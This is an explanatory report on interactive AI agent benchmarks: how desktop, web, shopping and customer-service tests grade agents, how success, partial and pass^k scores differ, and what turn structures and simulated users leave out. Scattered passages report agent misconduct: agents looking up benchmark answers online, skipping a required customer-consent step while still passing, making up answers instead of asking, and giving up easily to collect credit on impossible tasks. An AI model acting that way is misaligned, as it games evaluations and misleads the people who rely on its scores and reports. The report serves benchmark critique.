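# What interactive agent benchmarks leave out: turns, query counts, domains and live feedback in tool-use, web, desktop and shopping tests

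## How interactive agent benchmarks work

An interactive agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that act on software instead of only answering questions. The system receives an instruction and tries to carry it out on a website, on a desktop or through database tools. A grader then decides whether it succeeded. Developers quote the scores when they release new systems, and buyers may read them as a sign of how much office work, customer service or shopping they could hand over. Whether that reading is right depends on which situations the tasks leave out.

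In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a model that responds to a prompt with text. An agent moves through an environment over many rounds, uses tools such as a browser or a command line, and often processes hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in a single attempt. A program called a scaffold connects the model to the software by showing the model the current state of the environment and passing on its actions. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even where a leaderboard lists only the model.

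### One desktop task from start to score

The OSWorld benchmark tests agents on everyday computer tasks. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, the agent receives the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." It also gets a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, that runs Ubuntu Linux and has a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint.

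A single file defines each OSWorld task. According to the benchmark's documentation, the file holds the instruction, a list of set-up commands, the name of a grading function, the location where the agent's result should appear, and a reference to compare it with. In one example, the set-up commands start the Chrome browser and open a blog post, the agent must save the page as a PDF on the desktop, and the grading function compares that PDF with one made from the same address. Before each run the machine returns to a stored snapshot, so every agent starts from the same settings. In *OSWORLD*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues begin many tasks partway through the work, with files open and windows arranged, because people often ask for help at that point. Their 369 tasks have 302 different starting states.

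The agent then works in a loop, which Xie and colleagues describe with a standard model from decision theory, the partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, much of which is not visible on the screen. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, which is a screenshot, a text listing of the elements on the screen (the accessibility tree), or both. It returns an action *a*ₜ. The computer carries out the action and moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the agent receives its next observation. Each such round is a step. In the original OSWorld set-up, an action is a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, so one step can contain several clicks. A user turn, by contrast, is one message from the person to the agent. The slide task has one user turn, however many steps the agent takes.

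The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it runs out of steps. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps and at most 30 minutes. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that when the benchmark's makers re-ran their tests, OpenAI's o3 model scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on the step limit.

A logged run of the slide task shows how untidy the middle can be. It comes from Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, a variant that adds 158 ready-made tools to the mouse and keyboard. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI programs to other software.) The agent took eight actions:

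1. It requested the number of slides.
2. It tried to duplicate the last slide and failed, because it had given a wrong target position.
3. It counted the slides again.
4. It repeated the call that had just failed, with the same result.
5. It duplicated a slide successfully, using a different slide number and position.
6. It repeated the twice-failed call, which now went through.
7. It saved the file.
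8. It ended the run and reported success.

An agent in the original OSWorld has no such tools, so it would have to select the two slides in the side panel, copy and paste them, and save, all by mouse and keyboard.

No one watches the run to grade it. When the agent stops, the test software can bring a window to the front or save a file, and it then fetches whatever the grader needs. For office documents, Xie and colleagues mainly check the final file by comparing it with a reference copy or inspecting particular attributes. One of OSWorld's grading functions compares two PowerPoint files. The two failed calls in the logged run would not lower the agent's score under this scheme, since only the final state counts.

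That makes the grader easy to run and repeatable, and it lets the agent choose how to complete the task, but the score doesn't show which method the agent used. One OSWorld task is to cut a clip from a video using the image editor GIMP. Xie and colleagues saw an agent cut the clip with a typed command without ever opening GIMP, and they listed the task among those that are easier for agents than for people.

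In the version of the slide task that Jia and colleagues ran, the instruction specifies the order of the resulting slides: A, B, copy of A, copy of B. The shorter wording could also mean that each copy should follow its original. A grader with a single reference file would accept one order and reject the other.

### From single grades to a success rate

The main result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed in full. If there are *N* tasks and task *i* gets a grade *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the success rate is the number of tasks with *r*ᵢ = 1 divided by *N*. Some benchmarks also report a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work. The two scores can differ widely. In WebShop, an online shopping test, the best agent of 2022 averaged 62.4 points out of 100 for how closely its purchases matched the request, but fully met only 28.7% of requests.

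OSWorld's early figures mix full passes with some partial credit, because its graders can award a fraction of a point and the published "success rate" averages those fractions in. For example, GPT-4 scored 6.77% on the 47 slide tasks, which comes to 3.18 tasks rather than a whole number. The effect on the overall score is probably small. Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *OSWorld* project page (2024) now points readers to a successor, OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, whose leaderboard reports the two measures separately. Epoch AI charts the share of the 108 tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and records the average share of checkpoints met as a separate figure.

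A success rate also needs a floor and a ceiling to make sense. OSWorld's floor is 8.1%, the score an agent would get by giving up at once on every task. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, usually because the software lacks the feature the user wants, and an agent earns full marks on them by giving up. Of the 26 combinations of model and input format in Xie and colleagues' main results, 21 scored below this floor. Xie and colleagues noticed that some models tended to declare failure easily and so gained undeserved points on the impossible tasks.

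The ceiling is also below 100%. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the OSWorld tasks. In the same study, people completed 88% of a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena, a web benchmark. Some of these failures will be due to human carelessness and others to faults in the tasks, but the study does not separate the two. The best agent in the 2024 paper completed 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks. By July 2025, XLANG Lab had recorded 60.76% for the best system on the repaired tasks, so the first scores mostly reflect the models of the time.

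Averages over one attempt per task say nothing about consistency. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench therefore comes with a stricter measure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds in *c* of them, the estimate for that task is

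pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds six times out of eight. Its ordinary success rate on the task is 75%, but pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. The gap shows up in practice as well. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, and pass^8 was only about 25%.

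The scaffold affects all these numbers. When Jia and colleagues gave o3 their extra tools, its success rate within 15 steps rose from 8.3% to 20.4% on the same underlying tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, then used language models to search the logs. They found that one scaffold for tau-bench had leaked data, which had not been apparent from the score alone. The leak invalidated the scaffold's results, so they discarded them.

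### Six benchmarks from 2022 to 2024

Six benchmarks from these years are the main reference points. They predate most systems now in use, but later tests often extend them or are designed to fix their flaws.

Yao, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University built **WebShop** (2022), a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon, and paid crowdworkers to write shopping requests. They wanted a test with realistic language that could grow large without a human judge, so a program grades each purchase by its type, attributes, options and price.

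**ToolBench** (2023), from a group led by Tsinghua University in Beijing, trains and tests models on calling web services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. It was meant to test whether a model could pick the right services from a very large catalogue and call them correctly.

**AgentBench** (2023), also led from Tsinghua, uses eight separate environments to compare language models as agents on different kinds of problems. Each task stays within one environment.

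**WebArena** (2023), from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent errands on working replicas of websites. The replicas are meant to make the tasks both realistic and repeatable, which is hard to do on the open internet.

**OSWorld** (2024) extends the idea to a whole computer, including tasks that use more than one application. It was built mainly by the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, with partners at Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. Nine student authors spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks.

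In **tau-bench** (2024), from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer, and the agent must serve that customer using database tools while following a written company policy. Yao and colleagues built it because earlier tests left out both the conversation and the rules.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who speaks, and how often | Domains | Where feedback comes from | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
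| WebShop (2022) | 12,087 instructions, training and test together | User, once, in writing | Shopping in 5 product categories | Simulated shop with a fixed search engine | Program that scores the purchase |
| ToolBench (2023) | Large training set, with a separate test set | User, once | Web services of many kinds | Responses from APIs | Language model |
| AgentBench (2023) | 1,091 | Opening instruction only | Eight environments, from databases to games | A separate program for each environment | Programs (7 functions) |
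| WebArena (2023) | 812, from 241 templates | User, once | Shopping, forums, software projects, site management | Site replicas | Mainly programs (5 functions) |
| OSWorld (2024) | 369, or 361 without Google Drive; 43 more on Windows | User, once | Office, browser, email, media, images, code, system settings | Virtual machine, partly with live websites | Programs (134 functions) |
| tau-bench (2024) | 115 retail, 50 airline | Simulated user, over several turns | Customer service | Database tools and the simulated user | Comparison of databases, plus required facts in the replies |

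The task counts for AgentBench and WebArena, and the numbers of grading functions, come from a comparison by Xie and colleagues. WebShop's task count is more than thirty times OSWorld's, but it includes instructions meant for training, and all of its tasks are of the same kind and use the same grading function. WebArena's 812 tasks were made by filling different details into 241 sentence templates. OSWorld has two official sizes because eight tasks depend on Google Drive accounts that often fail to load, and its makers accept results with or without those tasks.

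### Coverage gaps and grading errors

A benchmark can mislead in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is a coverage gap, which is a condition of real use that no task includes. In the slide task, the person who wants the copies writes one sentence and sends nothing more. In an office, the same person might come back to say that the second copy needs a new title, or the agent might ask what order the copies should go in. Yao and colleagues criticized ToolBench and other tool-use tests for this kind of gap, because the user gives a single instruction that already contains all the necessary information. Better grading cannot fix a coverage gap, because no task in the benchmark includes the missing condition.

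A grading error occurs when a benchmark includes a task but scores it wrongly. Epoch AI's reviewers checked every OSWorld task and found serious errors in about 10% of them, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks. Some graders were too strict, such as one for a task that asks for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of the month. It also required pick-up and return at noon, which is not in the instruction. Other graders were too lax. In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and wants the view zoomed out "a little bit", but the grader accepted any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In another case, the reference answer to a calculation was wrong.

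OSWorld needed repairs after its first release, despite more than 400 hours of checks beforehand. XLANG Lab later collected over 300 reports of problems, and about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions had several reasonable readings, and some graders rejected correct work. In a task about double line spacing, for example, the empty line between two paragraphs could reasonably have single or double spacing.

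Grading errors and coverage gaps call for different remedies. Grading errors can raise or lower the score, but a reader can estimate the largest effect they could have. If 10% of 361 tasks are faulty, about 36 grades are in doubt, and the true success rate lies within ten percentage points of the reported one. An error of that size would not change the ranking of two systems that score 20% and 60%, but it could if they score 85% and 88%. Anyone with access to the logs can find such errors by checking runs by hand. A coverage gap does not affect the score, and the benchmark's own data is little help in finding one. Someone has to compare the task list with the work that people want done.

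Some borderline cases are best treated as errors in grading an existing task. The policy in tau-bench requires the agent to get a customer's explicit consent before it processes a return, but the grader checks only the final database and certain facts in the replies. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that skips the question can still get full marks, even though consent is part of the task. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents searching online for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the problem. If the grader gives credit for a copied answer, that is also a grading error.

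Coverage gaps can arise in any part of a benchmark's design. The interaction depends on how often the user speaks, how long the agent must keep going, and how closely a simulated user resembles a real person. Coverage also depends on the number of tasks and the kinds of work and software they draw on. Other design choices are whether feedback comes from stored responses, copied sites or live services, and whether the environment changes while the agent is working.

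## Turn structure: how often the user speaks and how long the agent must act

Many benchmark papers call their tasks "multi-turn". In customer-service tests this usually means that the user sends several messages, but in desktop tests it can mean that the agent acts many times while the user stays silent. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) calls each agent step a "turn", so a task with 300 such turns may include only one user message.

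Tool calls need to be counted separately from steps because one step can include several calls. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls but only 103 steps per task. When XLANG Lab limited it to one call per step, it averaged about 190 calls and 190 steps.

The number of user turns and the number of agent steps vary independently. A customer may exchange ten messages with an agent that makes only two database lookups, while an assistant in an accounts department may work for hours from a one-sentence request. Frequent user turns test whether an agent asks the right questions and takes in the answers, while a long run of steps tests whether it sticks to the original requirements and catches its own mistakes.

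### One flight change in four designs

Suppose a customer has a Friday flight from Boston to Denver and wants to fly on Saturday instead. She must arrive before noon and will pay at most $100 for the change. A benchmark can present her request in four ways, which differ in what the user does after the opening message.

In WebArena and OSWorld, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone. The instruction for the flight change would have to include the booking number, the new date, the arrival time, the price limit and permission to charge the saved card. The agent finds a flight and rebooks, and a grader checks the final booking. This tests whether the agent can operate the booking system, but not whether it would have asked before charging the card, because the customer has already agreed. An agent that stops to ask a sensible question may even do worse than one that guesses,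 since nobody is there to answer.

The user's messages can also follow a script, as in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, version 3, a 2024 test of how well models call functions. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard's user as revealing a fixed sequence of requests one at a time. For the flight change, the script might be "Which Saturday flights reach Denver before noon?", then "Take the cheapest", then "Add a checked bag". The agent now has to remember the conversation to work out that "the cheapest" refers to the list it has just given and that the bag belongs to the new booking. Every agent receives the same messages, which makes the results easy to compare. But the script is written before any agent replies, so if the agent asks whether a stopover is acceptable, the next message is still "Take the cheapest".

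In tau-bench, a language model plays the customer and replies as the conversation develops. It would receive private notes about the $100 limit and the noon deadline, and might open with "I need to change my flight." The agent has to find out the rest. If the only morning flight costs $140 extra, the agent must tell the customer, who can then accept a later flight or keep her booking. This tests much of a human service agent's job, including explaining rules and getting consent. But two attempts at the same task can take different courses. Chen and colleagues object that a customer simulated this freely can steer the conversation and even decide when the task is over, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent or the simulator caused a failure.

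Under dual control, the customer can act as well as talk. For example, an airline might not issue a new ticket until the customer accepts the fare in its phone app, but the app has logged her out. The agent can't see her screen or use her phone, so it has to tell her where to tap, interpret what she reports, and check the airline's database for her acceptance. This kind of test can reveal when an agent knows the right fix but can't guide a customer through it. Failures are again hard to trace, because the agent may have given a poor instruction or the simulated customer may have followed a good one badly.

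### Guiding a customer who holds some of the controls

The main dual-control benchmark is tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench. Barres dates it to June 2025 in *news*, a running list of releases. It adds technical support for a telephone company as a subject area. For example, when a customer's mobile data stops working, some possible repairs are made in the company's systems and others on the customer's own phone.

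A program assembles the telecom tasks from small parts. Each part has a fault (such as a phone left in flight mode), the action that repairs it, and a check that the repair worked. Combining several faults makes a harder task, and the designers still know its solution.

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) then compared two conditions. In one, the agent worked without a user and held all the tools, including those on the phone. In the other, it had to get a simulated customer to carry out the steps on the phone. Success fell considerably in the second condition. The technical problems were of the same kind in both, so the drop reflects the extra work of communicating and coordinating, along with any mistakes by the simulated customer. A company that tested a support agent only without a user would overestimate how well it handles calls.

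### Asking questions, reporting problems and getting approval

AppWorld-UL ("user in the loop") covers a wider range of reasons for talking to the user. It builds on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated everyday apps, modelled on services such as Amazon and Spotify, and about 475 APIs. Chen and colleagues took tasks that an agent could finish alone and altered them so that the agent needed something from the user.

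Some of the altered tasks are underspecified. For example, the user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week", but the account shows several shirts. Others are infeasible as stated, perhaps because the larger size is out of stock, so the agent has to report the problem and get a new goal. In the rest, the agent could go ahead but needs approval, perhaps because the price has risen.

Chen and colleagues write each task as a tuple (*I*, *S*₀, *E*, *K*), where *I* is the instruction, *S*₀ the starting state, *E* the grading function and *K* the knowledge that only the user has. *K* is empty in an ordinary single-instruction task, but in AppWorld-UL it is a list of questions with their answers. The simulated user checks whether the agent's question matches one on the list. If it does, the user gives the answer in natural wording. Otherwise, the user deflects with a reply such as "Please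 decide it yourself". The grader can therefore check whether the agent asked for everything it needed, as well as whether the final state of the apps is right.

Of the 516 tasks, 306 involve one kind of interaction and 210 combine two or three. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote code to operate the apps, completed 48.6% of all tasks. It succeeded on 61.8% of the infeasible tasks and 60.8% of those needing approval, but only 50.0% of the underspecified ones and 35.7% of those combining interactions. The scaffold again made a large difference, as the same model completed 27.3% with ordinary function calls instead of code.

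How much of the difficulty comes from having to ask? Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5:

| Condition | Tasks completed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Original AppWorld tasks, no user needed | 85.3% |
| Altered tasks, with all the user's answers in the prompt | 78.1% |
| Altered tasks, agent has to ask | 41.8% |
| Altered tasks, user refuses to answer | 12.8% |

The alterations made the tasks slightly harder, which accounts for some of the seven-point drop between the first two rows. Success fell a further 36 points when agents had to ask questions. The 41.8% counts only runs in which the agent also asked every necessary question, but this should matter little, because agents that reached the right final state had asked all of them. In failed runs, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the questions they needed to. Some did not notice that anything was missing. Others noticed but made up an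 answer, or asked correctly and then forgot part of the original request.

The conversations are still short. The underspecified and infeasible tasks need one question each, and the combined tasks need 2.5 on average. The user speaks only when the agent asks something. The score does not penalise unnecessary questions, so an agent that asks far too many can still get full marks. Chen and colleagues did not want to punish reasonable questions missing from their list.

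### Longer tasks with little conversation

Other benchmarks give the agent longer tasks but leave out most of the conversation. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao et al., 2025) has 532 tedious tasks on four of WebArena's sites, each with a single instruction. In one, the agent must add up the comments on the top 40 posts of a forum. In another, it must read pricing rules on one page and apply them to an order on a different page.

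GPT-4o completed 42.8% of tasks on WebArena but at most 6.8% on WebChoreArena. GPT-5 reached 48.3% on WebChoreArena, close to the 50.2% that eight students achieved on a sample with one task per template. The students failed mostly through oversights such as miscounting. Task length explains only part of GPT-4o's drop, because Miyai and colleagues also tried early task ideas on a Claude-based agent and used its weaknesses to refine the design.

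OSWorld 2.0 makes each long task a single workflow whose parts depend on each other, rather than making it hard through repetition or by combining unrelated errands. In an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and enter everything in an old-fashioned web portal. A new email then changes the plan, and the agent should tell the user about inconsistencies in the evidence before submitting.

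| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a person | about 2 minutes | about 1.6 hours |
| Length of an agent's run | about 30 steps | 318 tool calls, one per step (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Applications and services per task, on average | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Tasks completed by Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% (repaired version) | 20.6% |

The last row compares one model on two benchmarks from the same laboratory, so it is good evidence that a high OSWorld score does not carry over to longer office work. It is weaker evidence about the effect of length alone, because OSWorld 2.0 also has more specialised software, more information hidden in old records, and an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

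Results within OSWorld 2.0 come closer to isolating the effect of task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, or any task longer than that. The times are human estimates, and each group contains only a few of the 108 tasks, so small differences between neighbouring groups mean little. Longer tasks also tend to involve more applications. Still, the downward trend fits the logs, in which XLANG Lab and collaborators saw agents operate the software competently but lose track of constraints, miss new information and skip checks. The agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them.

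Giving an agent more steps does not always help. According to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, limited to one call per step, made most of its gain between 150 and 300 steps, rising from 4.6% to 13.0%, and reached 13.9% at 500.

Long tasks also make repeated attempts expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best configuration, or roughly $7,800 for all 108. Measuring pass^8 would take eight such runs and more than $60,000. Spending that much to test an agent's reliability on long tasks is hard to justify, even though a failure after an hour of work is worse than one after two minutes.

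These tasks are long but contain little conversation. XLANG Lab and collaborators tagged only six of the 108 as requiring the agent to initiate contact with the user. AppWorld-UL, by contrast, gives the agent many reasons to consult the user, with shorter stretches of work in between.

### Recent OSWorld 2.0 scores

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June 2026, but many of the published figures are partial scores. In tests by the benchmark's makers, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of tasks.

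The gap arises because successes cluster in certain tasks. If each checkpoint had an independent 54.8% chance of passing, an agent would pass 27 in a row less than once in ten million attempts. The agent actually finished a fifth of the tasks, so its successes must be concentrated. The zero scores also suggest clustering, since GPT-5.5 earned nothing on 19% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%.

Press reports sometimes confuse partial scores with binary completion rates. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) reported a 73% "success rate" for Simular's agent Sai and inferred that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention. Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, which collects results from many sources, lists the 73% as a partial score and gives Sai's binary completion as 28.25%. On the tasks it did not finish, Sai must have met about 62% of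 the checkpoints on average. A person would have had to find and fix whatever was wrong in nearly three-quarters of the tasks, almost the reverse of Cross's conclusion.

The most recent figures, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, are partial scores on an offline set of tasks from a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The table below compares these scores with results for which both measures are available. A dash means Anthropic's comparison gives no binary figure.

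| System | Binary completion | Partial score | Version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 87.2% | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 81.5% | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5% | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 2.0, with modified tasks and grading | Anthropic, via Steel |
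| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 2.0 | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 2.0 | Simular, via Steel |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 2.0 | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 2.0 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 2.0 | XLANG Lab |

None of these comparisons include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which Steel lists as a partial score on an offline subset. Anthropic's table lists the same model at 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 and 83.5% on OSWorld 2.1. Changing the version and settings can apparently add six or seven points for the same model, so the increase from Fable 5.1's 77.9% to Fable 5.2's 89.3% overstates the improvement. On OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 scored about six points higher than Fable 5.1.

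Binary completion has roughly doubled since the first results, from about 20% to over 40%, though the exact figure is less certain. Snorkel AI's 44.33% for Claude Opus 5 cannot come from one attempt at each of 108 tasks, since 47 successes would make 43.5% and 48 would make 44.4%. It presumably averages several runs or leaves some tasks out. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting has only 31.43%. The official leaderboard doesn't help with newer systems because it had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated in early September.

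The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completed fewer tasks. Steel ranks systems by partial score because it separates them better, which is reasonable for tracking progress. Binary completion is more useful to a buyer who wants to hand over whole tasks, but Anthropic's table does not report it for the newest models.

### Conversations that remain rare

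In real work, people change their minds. The customer with the Denver flight might write that she would rather go on Sunday after the agent has already found a Saturday seat. AppWorld-UL lets the user change goals, but only in reply to a question or problem the agent has raised. A scripted user could easily announce a change unprompted, though the message might no longer fit what the agent has done. Coding tests have gone a little further. Snorkel AI lists a top score of 32.14% on SlopCode Bench, which measures how agents cope with evolving software requirements.

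The text-based tests described above also leave out interruptions, since the user waits until the agent has finished. A customer on the telephone can cut in while the agent is still talking. tau-Voice (2026), a speech-based relative of tau2-bench, is designed for full-duplex conversation, in which both sides can speak at once. Barres calls it the first benchmark to do this for realistic customer-service tasks. In OSWorld 2.0, which tests desktop work, the simulated user answers questions but cannot stop an agent that is about to send the wrong file.

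None of these benchmarks gives the agent several users with different wishes. The closest are the 39 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that contain outdated or contradictory information, where the agent has to work out which record is valid. Two managers who want different things from the same report pose a different problem, because both may be right about what they want, and the agent needs to know who has the authority to decide.

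Work across several sessions is also uncommon. A typical run starts from a prepared state and ends with a grade. OSWorld 2.0 supplies a history of old messages and earlier reports, but the agent did not create it, so it never has to deal with its own earlier choices, such as a bad file name, or resume a job it left unfinished. Snorkel AI also lists Continual Learning Bench, which measures whether agents improve over a sequence of connected tasks, but learning from experience is only part of what a returning user would expect.

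### What single-instruction tests do well

Single-instruction tests have advantages that richer designs give up. When the instruction contains everything the agent needs, a failure points to the agent's execution or a fault in the task, since no simulated customer could have given a misleading answer. Other researchers can also repeat the test under nearly the same conditions.

The richer tests depend on this too. Chen and colleagues could measure how much having to ask questions lowered GPT-5.5's success rate because they started from complete tasks, on which it succeeded 85.3% of the time. Without that baseline, a score of 41.8% could have meant that the model was bad at operating the apps. The solo condition in tau2-bench provides the same kind of baseline.

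Miyai and colleagues deliberately chose clear instructions because they prioritised reliable grading. They accept that agents need to handle ambiguous requests in real use, and they acknowledge that such controlled tasks may underrepresent the unpredictability of the real web. The trade-off seems fair for measuring whether an agent can collect forty numbers and add them up correctly.

Some real work also has this form. For example, a person might give one instruction in the evening to enter a stack of invoices by morning, then be asleep when questions come up.

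## Simulated users compared with real people

Hiring people to play the customer in every run is slow and expensive, so tests such as tau-bench use a language model instead. The score then measures how well an agent serves that model, which helps someone buying an agent only if people would get similar results. Two research groups checked this in 2026 by having people play the customer in tau-bench.

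### How tau-bench simulates a customer

Every tau-bench task includes an instruction that only the simulated user receives. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction describes her as in debt, sad and very brief in how she speaks.

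The conversation then runs like this:

1. The simulated user, GPT-4 in the original version, writes an opening message based on the instruction.
2. The agent, which has not seen the instruction, either replies or makes a tool call.
3. After each reply, the user model receives the whole conversation so far and produces the next message. It samples its words with some randomness, so the same customer phrases her request differently in every attempt.
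4. The simulated user never sees the tool calls or their results. If the agent misquotes a price, the user has no independent way to notice.
5. When the simulated user treats the matter as closed, it sends a stop signal. A run also ends once the agent has taken 30 actions.

The grader then scores the conversation as *r* = *r*_action × *r*_output. Each factor is either 1 or 0: *r*_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and *r*_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required facts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei Davis has to choose between two options. The agent passes if it returns the bottle with the refund going to her credit card, changes nothing else, and mentions the savings from both options, $54.04 and $41.64.

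This grading works only if each instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If an instruction left out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose PayPal in one attempt and a gift card in the next, and the grader would reject one of them. Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each draft instruction, read the conversation, fixed any ambiguity they found and tried again. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

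The method is fast and objective, but it limits what a customer can want. Mei Davis can word her request however she likes, but she needs a fixed preference about everything the database records. She can't be indifferent between two refund methods, let the agent talk her into a better chair, or decide to keep the bottle after hearing that she would get $54.04 for it. Real shoppers often do these things, but any of them could leave the database in a state that the grader rejects, however well the agent behaved. The same restriction rules out a request for "something nice for my sister".

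Simulated users also make mistakes. For tau2-bench, Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of a set of conversations. They found user errors in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones, and errors serious enough to make the task impossible in 12% and 13%. In the telecom tasks, which use dual control, 16% of conversations had user errors and 6% had errors that serious. Yao and colleagues suggest that some user mistakes are realistic, since agents have to cope with real customers who differ in skill and knowledge. This is a fair defence when a simulated customer accepts a recommended lamp without checking its features, but a weak one when the customer contradicts their own goal.

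### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people on all 165 tau-bench tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in a typed chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and then fill in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations and a measure of how much people differ. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulators.

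People and GPT-4o wrote quite differently when playing the same customer. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, and the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used polite words such as "please" in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o.

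Zhou and colleagues turned such differences into scores with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a feature *m* has the value *M*ₘ for the simulator and *H*ₘ for people, then

Dice*ₘ* = 100 × 2 min(*M*ₘ, *H*ₘ) / (*M*ₘ + *H*ₘ).

A feature scores 100 when its values for simulated users and real people are identical. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and about 7 for short messages. The score depends only on the ratio of the two values, so a feature that appears in 1% of one side's messages and 3% of the other's gets the same score as one at 20% and 60%. The researchers averaged the features into four dimensions: communication style (D1), how the user gives information (D2), clarification (D3) and reaction to errors (D4).

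To compare outcomes, they sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculated an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (|*S*_b| / *N*) × |*p*_sim(*b*) − *p*_human(*b*)|.

Here *S*_b is the set of tasks in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and the two *p* values are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Bins matter because errors in different bins can cancel out in the overall average. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each half is its own bin. With a simulator, an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With people, it succeeds on 80% and 40%. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 0.10.

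The User-Sim Index combines all of this with a comparison of survey answers:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

Eval is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the mean absolute difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached an index of 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

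| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings (Eval) | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
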